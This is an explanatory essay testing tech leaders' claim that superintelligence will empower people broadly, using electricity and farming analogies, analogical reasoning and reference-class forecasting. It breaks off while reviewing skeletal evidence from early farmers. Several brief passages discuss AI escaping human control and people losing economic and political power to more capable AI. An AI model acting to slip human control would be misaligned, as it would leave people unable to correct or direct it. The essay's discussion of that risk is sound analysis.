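# Historical analogies and the argument that superintelligence will empower people broadly

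## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The argument that superintelligence will empower people broadly is a forecast based on the history of earlier technologies. Its proponents hold that better farming, steam engines and electricity left most people richer and freer, and that machines that think better than people do will have the same effect on a larger scale. Its two best-known proponents, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, run companies that are trying to build such machines. Both have made the case in essays and speeches since mid-2025, partly to governments that are deciding how tightly to regulate artificial intelligence.

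Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. A system that could outdo the best lawyers, chemists and generals at their jobs would count, unlike a program that only plays chess better than anyone. Both companies write about superintelligence as something in the future, though their leaders often use the word loosely to mean a product that helps with one kind of task, or AI in general.

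A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Factories, homes and hospitals came to run on it, generators got better for decades, and it led to radio and the computer.

Empowerment is the slipperiest of the terms, because it can mean a gain in any of four things:

- Living standards: a family that buys a refrigerator eats better and shops less often.
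- What a person can do: a tenant with no legal training works out, with a chatbot's help, whether her landlord may keep the deposit.
- Bargaining power: a nurse in a town short of nurses can turn down a bad contract and expect a better offer.
- Political say: a labourer who gains the vote can help to remove a government that ignores him.

These four don't have to rise together. A translator whose software doubles her speed can do more, but if every other translator has the same software, agencies may pay her less per page. A well-fed subject of an absolute monarch has a good living standard but no political say. So when someone predicts that a technology will empower people, the prediction may be about one of the four and the evidence about another.

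### Farmers, steam engines and power lines

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that as recently as 200 years ago 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive. He argued that technology has since freed much of humanity to think less about subsistence and more about "the pursuits we choose". He called superintelligence a new era in some ways and "just a continuation of historical trends" in others.

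The farming story is about living standards, with some free time added. Zuckerberg attached it to a promise of "personal empowerment", an era in which people have greater agency to improve the world in the directions they choose. That promise concerns what people can do, and it leans towards political influence. The farming story doesn't support it, since a family can stop ploughing without gaining any influence over the world's direction.

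Zuckerberg did recognise that people could have high living standards without being empowered. He wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He plainly thought this a bad outcome, even if the dole were generous. He left open whether superintelligence would become a tool for personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society, but wrote that this would probably be settled during the rest of the decade.

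In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected access to advanced AI to become a foundational utility within years, "on par with electricity, clean water, or food". Taken literally, this comparison is about living standards, but OpenAI then named its goal as helping people achieve their own goals, which is about what a person can do. In many countries, a public authority also regulates what water and electricity companies may charge and requires them to serve everyone. OpenAI touched on this side of the comparison only lightly, saying that society should support making AI tools widely available.

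By April 2026 the comparison had become more ambitious. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that AI, like earlier technologies, "will give people more capability and agency", and that what people can do with it will "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. Here empowerment explicitly means what a person can do. Altman then moved to political say when he discussed whether future power will be held by a handful of companies that control superintelligence or by people in a decentralised way. To his credit, he gave the different senses separate headings. Under "Democratization" he asked that democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, settle the key decisions about AI. Under "Universal prosperity" he discussed living standards. Bargaining power hardly appears. He comes nearest to it when he writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone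 can take part in the value that AI creates, which reads like a concession that wages might not be enough to ensure this.

Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave the fullest version of the electricity story in *Built for broad benefit*. They asked readers to picture power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Before then, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand, kept food on ice and ended much of their day's activity at sunset. Electricity brought light, pumps, refrigerators and the radio, and later the machines and computers that sped up medicine and engineering. By the end of the century, they wrote, the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average real income by about 50%. The income figure looks far too low for the United States over that period, and if it is a mistake, it understates their case. They granted that the change took time and that many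 benefits arrived unevenly. But they cover how the lines reached such towns, and who paid for them, only with the words "as access spread", though both matter a good deal to the comparison.

The story of the town describes only living standards and new things a household could do. Later, Altman and Pachocki write about power in the political sense. They say that distributing it broadly will help lead to a better future, and that many people, companies and countries should be able to hold it. But having electricity in a farmhouse doesn't give its owner an extra vote in the state legislature or better terms from the bank. The essay needs a further reason to think that domestic gains bring political ones, and the story doesn't provide it.

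Zuckerberg put the historical claim most plainly in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that with each of humanity's many transformative advances, there was fear that people would be left behind, but humanity came out with "more people sharing greater prosperity, health, and freedom". He believes the same will be true of AI. The example of farmers appears again, now dated to before the industrial revolution, along with two brothers in a bicycle shop (the Wright brothers), a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity (Michael Faraday), and a kid in a garage with an idea about personal computers. Zuckerberg concluded that as everyone gets more powerful tools, "each person will become more capable of shaping the future, not less".

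That last step, from living standards such as prosperity and health to shaping the future, is the biggest shift in any of these texts. A better tool adds to what a person can do, but shaping the future is partly a contest, and a tool that everyone has doesn't obviously help anyone to win it. If two shopkeepers on the same street both acquire a brilliant adviser, both can run better shops, but neither gains on the other. Zuckerberg replies that people with equally strong AI systems will keep one another and large institutions in check, but that is a claim about the balance of power and would need its own defence even if the historical argument were flawless.

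He also uses "superintelligence" loosely in the essay. He writes of a superintelligent lawyer and a cybersecurity superintelligence, each of which might be superhuman in a single field, and one of his examples of personal superintelligence is an agent that plans weekend baking with his daughter. Even if there is good evidence that such a product empowers people, we could infer little from it about a system that does nearly all cognitive work better than anyone.

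Zuckerberg was more careful about jobs, where bargaining power would come in, than his opening suggests. He predicted more employment over time, and pointed to app developers and data-centre operators as jobs that didn't exist a generation ago. But his prediction depends on people's own capabilities growing as fast as automation does, in which case he expects the economy to stay in healthy balance. If the labs that aim to automate knowledge work take the lead, he expects a much harder transition. He wrote that automation won't necessarily outpace people, which is fair, but it still could.

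Altman made the electricity comparison to technology and trade ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that refusing AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea" for a country as refusing electricity was a century or more ago. The fullest account of the talk, Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026), reports that he added that an hour of light at night once cost five hours of work and that nobody today knows what it costs. He predicted that within ten years people will hardly talk about AI because they will expect it everywhere.

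Other speakers at the event made similar comparisons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that countries should treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that human-level AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ETV Bharat reported. According to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*, the American hosts hoped that the visiting governments would sign "Carolina Principles" committing them to a hands-off approach to AI regulation, which helps to explain why the comparison came up so often.

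Altman's argument to the ministers is different from Zuckerberg's and easier to defend. He claimed only that it would be a mistake for a country to refuse AI altogether. A country can be right to accept electricity even if many of its people stay poor or have no vote. Altman was also talking about AI in general, including the products OpenAI sells now, so agreeing with him would not give a minister reason to expect anything in particular from superintelligence.

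### The argument in numbered form

None of these authors sets out the reasoning step by step. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Past transformative technologies empowered most people.
2. Superintelligence resembles those technologies in whatever it was that produced that result.
3. Access to superintelligence will be wide.
4. So superintelligence will empower most people.

This is an argument from analogy, which infers that because two things are alike in known respects, they will be alike in a further one. Such arguments can make a conclusion likely without proving it. This one can do so only if "empower" means the same thing in the premise about history as in the conclusion about superintelligence. If the history is one of rising living standards, the argument can at most support the conclusion that superintelligence will raise living standards.

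The history in these texts is nearly all about living standards: lifespans, incomes, the price of light, refrigerators and hours no longer spent growing food. Some of it also concerns what people became able to do, but very little concerns bargaining power. On political say there are only general remarks. Zuckerberg observes that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not ended well, and Altman and Pachocki write that concentrated power makes societies fragile. Both remarks are plausible and give reasons to want power spread widely, but neither gives a reason to think that a new technology will spread it.

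The first premise also has a strong and a weak version. Zuckerberg's "each time" covers every transformative advance, so a single one that left most people worse off would refute it. The weaker version, which is enough for the argument, is a general tendency with some exceptions. Zuckerberg's sentence would still be true if humanity came out ahead only after a bad generation or two. But how superintelligence affects somebody who is forty now depends mostly on how long the bad period lasts.

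### "It will" and "it can, if"

Both men qualify the claim enough to change it. Immediately after comparing AI to steam and electricity, Altman warned that nothing guarantees the good outcome. Altman and Pachocki wrote that it "will not happen automatically", that transformative technologies can concentrate power or broaden it, and that a good future can't be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability and gains. Altman told the G20 ministers that AI stops being an equalising force if some invest early in computing capacity and others don't, and that if it isn't abundant, the rich will spend enormous sums to get it. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a post of 14 September 2026 in which he named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company.

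Zuckerberg sets much the same condition. Superintelligence has to be "broadly distributed", and people have to direct the significant majority of it towards their own goals. If a small number of individuals, businesses or governments hold it, or if AI itself does, he expects worse outcomes for everyone else. Near the start of Meta's August essay, he says he believes the historical pattern will hold for AI, but by the end he says he is optimistic "if these values lead the way".

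The forecast that superintelligence will empower most people is different from the claim that it can, if enough of them get to use and direct it. The second claim turns the premise about wide access into a condition. It is far easier to believe and may well be true, but someone who accepts it has learned what to work for and still doesn't know what will happen. A reader reassured by the electricity story has probably accepted the forecast, but the argument's proponents, once their conditions are included, are committed to something closer to the second claim.

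To support the forecast, they would have to show that access will be wide. They mostly offer their own plans. OpenAI's list of goals includes giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people do with their minds). Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people. Both men sell the product whose effects they are forecasting, and Altman told the ministers that he was biased and was defending his business.

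How much access each person gets also matters. An electric lamp is about as bright in a rich house as in a poor one, but AI becomes more useful with more computing capacity, which the industry calls compute. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says that AI's usefulness will "scale directly with compute power", and reports that the company's typical power user draws on seven times as much compute as its typical user and can produce more economically valuable work as a result. OpenAI expects AI to raise the floor for everyone and to raise the ceiling as well. That may happen, and it would improve living standards at the bottom, but bargaining power depends on the distance between the floor and the ceiling.

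The figures Altman gave the ministers imply a much larger gap. AI companies measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He estimated that the average person on Earth now accounts for about 100,000 tokens a month, up from zero six and a half years earlier, while the heaviest user he knows of uses hundreds of billions. He didn't have the exact numbers in front of him, but by these estimates the heaviest user consumes more than a million times as many tokens as the average person. The comparison calls for some caution, because a user on that scale is presumably running automated programs, perhaps on behalf of many customers. Altman's projection also supports his own side. If the trend holds for another six and a half years, the average person will use about 100 billion tokens a month, close to what the heaviest user consumes today. That would be very wide access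 by present standards, but it would require a further millionfold rise, and he didn't say how much the heaviest users would consume by then.

Meta would auction scarce compute to people who want more than the free version. Zuckerberg wrote that this would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price while directing capacity to the uses people collectively find most valuable. Auctions are often a good way to allocate something scarce, but they measure value by what people will pay, and a hedge fund can pay more than a village school for the same hour of computing. With free versions for billions and an auction for the rest, everyone could have a superintelligence while a small group has most of the available superintelligence.

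Wide access is also different from wide control, since every house on a street can have a socket while one company owns the power station. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press on the response of Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group. Lane agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI, meaning systems whose main components anyone may examine and modify, is important, but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems that Meta designed. In the same report, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, went further and called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants controllable AI tools, which he expects to bring individual flourishing and scientific breakthroughs, but he doubts that Meta or anyone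 else could control something far smarter than people.

### What the resemblance is supposed to be

Aguirre doubts the second premise, that superintelligence resembles the old technologies in whatever made them good for people. The company texts argue for this premise the least. The closest they come to explaining why electricity produced gains is that people were free to use it as they liked. Altman and Pachocki write that the wonder of light at night wore off quickly, but what people decided to do with the light continued to matter. Zuckerberg credits progress to people who had power in their hands and aspirations of their own. On this account, people relied on machines for force but supplied the purpose and ideas themselves.

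But both companies are building systems to supply ideas. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to contribute most through invention rather than automation. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, and it believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its own staff. Altman and Pachocki reply that the human role becomes more important as AI gets more capable, because people will set direction and bring judgement, taste and care. They may be right, but the rural town can't be evidence for it, since generators could not take over people's judgement. Altman told the ministers in Chapel Hill that a child growing up today will never be smarter than AI, and electrification did not put children of the 1920s in that position.

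OpenAI has acknowledged that the comparison may not extend to superintelligence. In November 2025 the company described two schools of thought. One sees AI as a "normal technology" that will progress like earlier revolutions, from the printing press to the internet, with time for society to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread in ways and at a speed humanity has not seen before. OpenAI treated AI at roughly its level at the time as a normal technology, but said that superintelligence, if it develops as the second school expects, would require more inventive policy than usual. A reader could accept all of this and conclude that electricity is a fair guide to the chatbots of 2025 but a poor one to superintelligence.

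OpenAI's own website also carries a gloomier view. *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture and published as the views of its author alone, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Competition then gives human managers a strong incentive to hand over control. The author allows that people might still do very well if the machines held them in high regard, but they might also lose economic power and then political power. The author dislikes the end of human primacy but reports that it is the technology industry's most common, though mostly unspoken, vision of the institutional future. If that report is accurate, many people in the industry privately expect AI to change society in a way quite unlike electric light did.

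OpenAI's position has also moved since the G20 meeting. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said AI should "maximize human empowerment" and gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. It argued that even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that reliably pursues what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The proposed limits, which have no obvious equivalent for electricity, could loosen as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow.

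## When does a historical comparison support a prediction?

Comparing superintelligence with electricity supports a prediction only if the similarities between them are relevant to the predicted outcome. Any two technologies differ in thousands of ways, so a critic of the comparison also has to find differences that are relevant to that outcome. Philosophers of science have worked out fairly exact ways to check whether a similarity or difference is relevant.

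### Likenesses and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* calls the known case in an argument from analogy the "source" and the new case the "target". In the company leaders' arguments, the source is electricity, farming, or steam, and the target is superintelligence.

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. The planets all orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse showed how to lay out such an argument as a table, with one column for the Earth and one for Mars. Each row holds a likeness between the two planets, which Hesse called a horizontal relation. Vertical relations connect the features of a single planet, as when one feature causes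 another. Most of the likenesses Reid listed are real, but having a moon and turning on an axis do little to explain why the Earth has life, so finding these features on Mars does little to suggest life there.

Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being predicted. She also ruled out any analogy whose target lacks something essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, which helped them a great deal, but they later discovered that heat is not conserved as a fluid is. Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable after that discovery, however many similarities remained, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

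A resemblance between two cases can make a conclusion less likely, although John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds to its probability unless we know it to be irrelevant. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which led one scientist to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but ancient Mars is more likely to have supported life because cold hinders it. Similarly, AI and electricity share a feature that counts against the prediction that AI will empower people broadly. Both depend on very expensive infrastructure, which favours a few large suppliers, so if ordinary people gained from electricity, they did so despite this feature.

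In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Paul Bartha first asks for a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the outcome. He then asks whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and whether any known difference would break it. Geometry offers a simple example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, a mathematician would list what the proof about rectangles relies on and check that each item has a counterpart in three dimensions. This is more useful than counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles. Economic history offers causes instead of proofs, so the equivalent is to find out what caused power stations to improve the lives of the families they supplied.

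*Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) applies Hesse's distinction to policies that succeeded in one place and failed in another. In one of its cases, California tried to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller classes, but the new policy set off mechanisms that worked against it. A state that shrinks all its classes at once has to find thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, a problem that a trial in selected schools doesn't have. So a cause can work the same way in a new place and still produce disappointing results when it is applied to everyone. The same doubt applies to promises of superintelligence for billions of people.

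### What would have to carry over from electricity

Suppose that superintelligence does become a general-purpose technology. That likeness would explain why its effects were wide, but it wouldn't explain why they were good. For that we need the causes of the gains from electricity, and at least five seem to matter:

1. Electricity made light, heat and motion cheap and took over tiring work. This raised living standards and added to what people could do. Superintelligence would have to make useful thinking cheap in the same way.
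2. Much of the saving reached users and didn't stay with the suppliers. For superintelligence to repeat this, competition, regulation or public provision would have to keep its price close to its cost.
3. People whose muscle work the motors took over still had something to sell. Someone had to run the machines, mend them and keep the accounts. (Horses had only their strength to offer, and did less well.) Bargaining power would survive superintelligence only if employers still wanted something from people that the machines couldn't supply more cheaply.
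4. The user decided what the current was for. A washing machine has no plans of its own. Superintelligence would have to stay under people's direction even where they couldn't follow its reasoning.
5. Governments went on needing ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave those people some hold over their rulers. Political say after superintelligence would need this or some other support.

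The first link looks likely to hold, since the companies are trying to sell cheap thinking. The second will hold only if somebody makes it happen. The third is doubtful from the start, because superintelligence by definition far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work, which is where many people went when machines took over physical work. Living standards could rise even if the third link failed, as long as goods became cheap enough or people had some income besides wages, but bargaining power depends on that link. So the comparison with electricity supports a forecast about living standards much better than one about bargaining power.

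A proponent might choose a friendlier source than electricity. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI to the invention of writing, which extended human memory without replacing the people who remembered things. They conclude that its promise lies in complementing human thought, and they support this with a formula for cognitive productivity:

P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

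Here C is human cognitive capacity, K is the knowledge people can get at, E is the effort they put in, A is a constant, and the exponents are positive and add up to one. Writing and printing increase K. AI multiplies C and E by factors of at least one. An extra unit of human capacity is therefore never worth less with AI than without it, but only because the formula treats AI as a multiplier on people. If human capacity fell to zero, so would output, however good the AI was. Later in the paper, Fang and colleagues write a second formula that adds up separate tasks, each done by either a person or an AI system. Under this formula, AI can do every task, and output can grow enormously while people contribute nothing. Comparing AI to writing fits the first formula, while comparing it to a mechanical loom fits the second, so the choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion.

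### Which past cases count?

People can forecast from history without any causal story. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing a school curriculum. The team can estimate how long the work will take by studying the task and its own members, which is the inside view. Or it can look at how long earlier teams took, which is the outside view, also called reference-class forecasting. The earlier teams are the reference class, the set of past cases used for the forecast. Someone who takes the outside view of superintelligence sets aside theories about how it will behave and asks how earlier technologies turned out.

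An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can change according to how we classify it, as Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. He argues that all the main accounts of probability face some version of this problem, including the one on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for forecasters who make many predictions together. An insurer with a million drivers, for example, can check which of its classes predict well. But those tools can't settle which class to use for a one-off event such as the arrival of superintelligence.

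AI fits at least three classes. The company leaders have in mind general-purpose technologies. AI could also be grouped with the two changes in the whole mode of production, farming and industry, or with arrivals of more capable agents, such as the arrival of humans, which went badly for most other apes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called arguments over which class of past cases to use "reference class tennis" in his essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One of his opponents had put belief in an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, with an alleged success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson preferred the class of sudden jumps in the rate of growth, in which the arrival of humans counts as a success. He counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

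*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives a reason to prefer farming and industry to electricity as precedents for superintelligence. It sorts the possible effects of AI into three levels, all practically irreversible. Narrowly transformative AI would change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most areas, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as farming or industry did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect this third level to come from systems that can perform most economically relevant tasks, a threshold that a superintelligence would far exceed.

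If Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are right, the story of the rural town and its power lines is a precedent for AI that brings middle-level change. Altman comes close to conceding this when he writes that what people do with AI will dwarf what they did with electricity. He can't easily hold both that AI is much bigger than electricity and that we can predict its effects from electricity's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced a top-level change on its own. The shifts to farming and industry came from clusters of technologies combined with other social changes, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI may itself be such a cluster.

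Their levels measure how broad and how extreme a change is, not whether anyone benefits. The definition of the top level includes the reversal of trends that people had thought practically irreversible, and the long rise in ordinary living standards could be one of them.

### Putting numbers on the record

A forecaster who has settled on a class still has to turn the record into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple way to do it. Assume that each new case in the class has the same unknown chance of success, and that before looking at the record we think every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

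(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps anyone from becoming certain after a short run of luck.

Suppose a technology counts as a success if it left most people with higher living standards. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 4/5 (80%) chance of success in the next case after three successes in three cases, and 11/12 (about 92%) after ten in ten. If closer study shows that three of the ten were failures, the chance drops to 8/12 (about 67%). If the class contains only farming and industry, the rule gives 75% if both succeeded and 50% if farming failed. If the class is arrivals of more capable agents, and the only case went badly, it gives 33%. The same formula therefore gives answers from 33% to 92%, depending on which class of cases is chosen.

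The number of cases also depends partly on how one chooses to count them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list eight general-purpose technologies: steam power, factories, railroads, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. These are not all independent cases, since the railways ran on steam and the internet runs on computers. Somebody who treats the whole period since 1770 as one industrial transformation has one success in one case, which gives 67%. She could raise that to 92% by splitting the period into ten inventions, without learning anything new.

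The bigger difficulty is that Laplace's rule works only if the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. Someone who has drawn ten white balls from an urn can be fairly confident that the next ball from that urn will be white, but she has learned nothing about the balls in a different urn. Critics of the company leaders' argument say that superintelligence belongs to a different population from past technologies, so a longer list of technologies that turned out well doesn't answer their objection.

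A longer record of successes helps only a little. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that superintelligence belongs with the earlier technologies, and a 30% chance of a good outcome if it doesn't. (I made up both figures, and the argument doesn't depend on them.) With a record of three successes in three, her overall probability is half of 80% plus half of 30%, or 55%. Ten in ten raises it to about 61%, and no number of successes could raise it above 65%. To move her much further, a proponent would have to show that superintelligence resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that mattered, which brings us back to Hesse and Bartha.

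### Cases that drop off the list

The historical record used in these comparisons favours successes. On the definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, a general-purpose technology "eventually comes to be widely used", which can only be judged late in its history and which excludes any technology that disappointed everyone. Chief executives writing about progress are also unlikely to mention leaded petrol or asbestos, which were once celebrated and spread round the world, though neither was as versatile as electricity.

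Survivorship bias can distort comparisons about people as well as technologies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history contains no complete break of the kind some expect from AI, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks into new institutions. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Old World and the New after 1492. States and markets did absorb it, but European diseases killed a very large part of the population of the Americas, and many of the societies that met the shock did not survive. Whether the world carried on is therefore a poor test of how a shock affected people, since it would count almost every disaster in history as a success.

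Makrehchi also cites nuclear weapons, which he says deterrence and treaties have kept within bounds. That is true so far, but if they had failed, there might be few people left to study the transitions humanity survived, so the good record is arguably weaker evidence than it seems. He still thinks AI carries extreme risks even if its typical effects are manageable, and that good outcomes won't come automatically.

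Hindsight distorts the list in another way. Because we know how electrification turned out, the laws, loans and price controls that came with it look like parts of the technology, but in 1900 they were still open political questions. The equivalent questions about superintelligence are open today, and a forecaster can't count on those decisions going well.

### Precedents in policy

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to American officials, proposed a method for using analogies in *Thinking in time* (1986). According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they wanted to stop decision-makers from treating analogies as answers when under pressure. Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody brings up a precedent, they list how it resembles the present case and how it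 differs before anyone draws a lesson.

A minister listening to Altman in Chapel Hill could have listed what was known, unclear and presumed. Under "known" she could put that AI can already do many kinds of mental work, and that its heaviest users get vastly more of it than the average person. Under "unclear" she might put whether anyone can control a system much smarter than people. Under "presumed" she would have to put the two claims the argument depends on most, that access will be wide and that people will go on setting the direction.

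She would also have had many other comparisons to choose from. In *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of AI metaphors in policy, Matthijs Maas collected 55 and sorted them by what they describe: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. "The new electricity" comes under uses, along with "labor substitute", "tool of power concentration or control" and "tool for empowerment or resistance". Each draws policymakers towards different problems. For example, those who think of AI as a substitute for labour will think about retraining and compensation.

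In his entry for electricity, Maas says the comparison directs attention to widespread use and industrial effects, but also to who gets the gains, the value of capital relative to labour, and inequality. The entry is surprising after the speeches in Chapel Hill, because a minister who followed the comparison through would have a list of things to regulate, which is hard to reconcile with a pledge to leave AI alone.

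The effect of a metaphor on opinion is easy to exaggerate. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people preferred law-and-order measures whether they read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus", though the "beast" group did so by a larger margin. He also holds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a court applying an old rule to a new machine, but it is too lenient for forecasting. If superintelligence leaves most people with less power than they had, a forecast of broad empowerment was wrong, however suitable the comparison seemed.

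### Why keep using precedents at all?

In a mailing-list debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky came close to concluding that history has nothing to offer forecasts about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He argued that such a forecast needs cases that are nearly independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that people tend to pick analogies after they have decided what the results should be.

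Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that many comparisons are useful without meeting so strict a condition. He then pointed out that Yudkowsky's own position belonged to a class of cases in which someone predicted an event and said it was too different from everything else for comparison. It's a good reply, because "this time is different" is an old claim and has often been wrong. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming in 1844, and in the late 1990s investors said the internet had made profits an outdated way to value a company. A fair count of such claims would be hard to make, since people remember the embarrassing ones. But even if a hundred had failed and none had come true, Laplace's rule would still give the next one about a 1% chance. The class also includes some company leaders' promises of unheard-of abundance, since they too predict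 a world unlike any before it.

Without precedents, a forecaster has to rely on theories about machines that nobody has built. Those theories may be correct, but they have no record of successful prediction, and their proponents disagree with one another. The critics also use analogies. Someone who argues from horses or apes has to explain why the same causes would apply to superintelligence, just as someone who argues from power lines does, and has fewer cases to work with.

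An analogy can also be useful when nobody yet understands the causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity he made in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, and he suggested they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal connection between this property and the twelve similarities. He was right, but he had claimed only that the idea was probable enough to test, adding, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run a small trial of superintelligence to find out whether most people gain, but we can check the causal links separately by looking at what happened on farms and where power lines were built, and at what AI is already doing to prices and pay.

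## Did agriculture empower the people who farmed?

Arguments about AI draw on two separate events in the history of farming and often merge them. About 12,000 years ago, people in the Middle East began to farm, and over the following millennia most of the world either took up farming independently or learned it from others. Mostly within the last few centuries, farms became so productive that most of the people who worked on them could leave. Robin Hanson counted the adoption of farming among the great jumps in growth, while Zuckerberg's story about people who grew food to survive is about the later move off the land.

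The difference matters because adopting agriculture moved people into farm work, while the later change moved them out of it. The hard-pressed farmers in Zuckerberg's story grew food to survive only because their distant ancestors had given up foraging. If leaving farm work was a liberation, it is doubtful that taking it up was one too, and the historical evidence for each should be checked separately.

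### What the skeletons show

Early farmers left no written records, so the evidence about their health comes mostly from their bones. In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of studies that compared foragers' skeletons with those of later farmers in many regions. Most of the studies suggested that health had declined. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, research in the 1980s linked farming to shorter adults and more bone disease, and later work has confirmed the finding, with occasional exceptions.

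Height is a useful measure because children who are often hungry or ill grow less, and the loss still shows in an adult's thigh bone. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, probably with less meat, and a failed harvest could mean famine. They also lived close together in permanent settlements, where infections spread easily.

The fall in height appears in many places. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declines in adult height in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports an estimated drop of about 9 cm for men in South Asia, though the skeletons behind that estimate are unevenly spread across regions and periods.

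But farmers may have been shorter partly because of their genes rather than their health. Many early farmers in Europe descended from migrants from the south-east, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall. The genetic component of height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Some of the height gap between the skeletons would therefore exist even if both groups had eaten equally well.

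Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. They collected long-bone measurements and ancient DNA data for 167 adults who lived across Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's actual height from the bones and a genetic score for height from the DNA. They then compared how far people in each period were above or below the height their scores predicted.

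People of the Neolithic, the period of Europe's first farmers, were 3.82 cm shorter than the earlier foragers on this measure. If there were no difference between the groups, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time (P = 0.040). When Marciniak and colleagues adjusted more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and the P value rose to 0.12, which most researchers would not consider a firm result. Only 23 of the 167 people studied lived before the Neolithic, and the genetic score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in height. The study provides some evidence, though not conclusive, that early European farmers grew up in worse health than the foragers.

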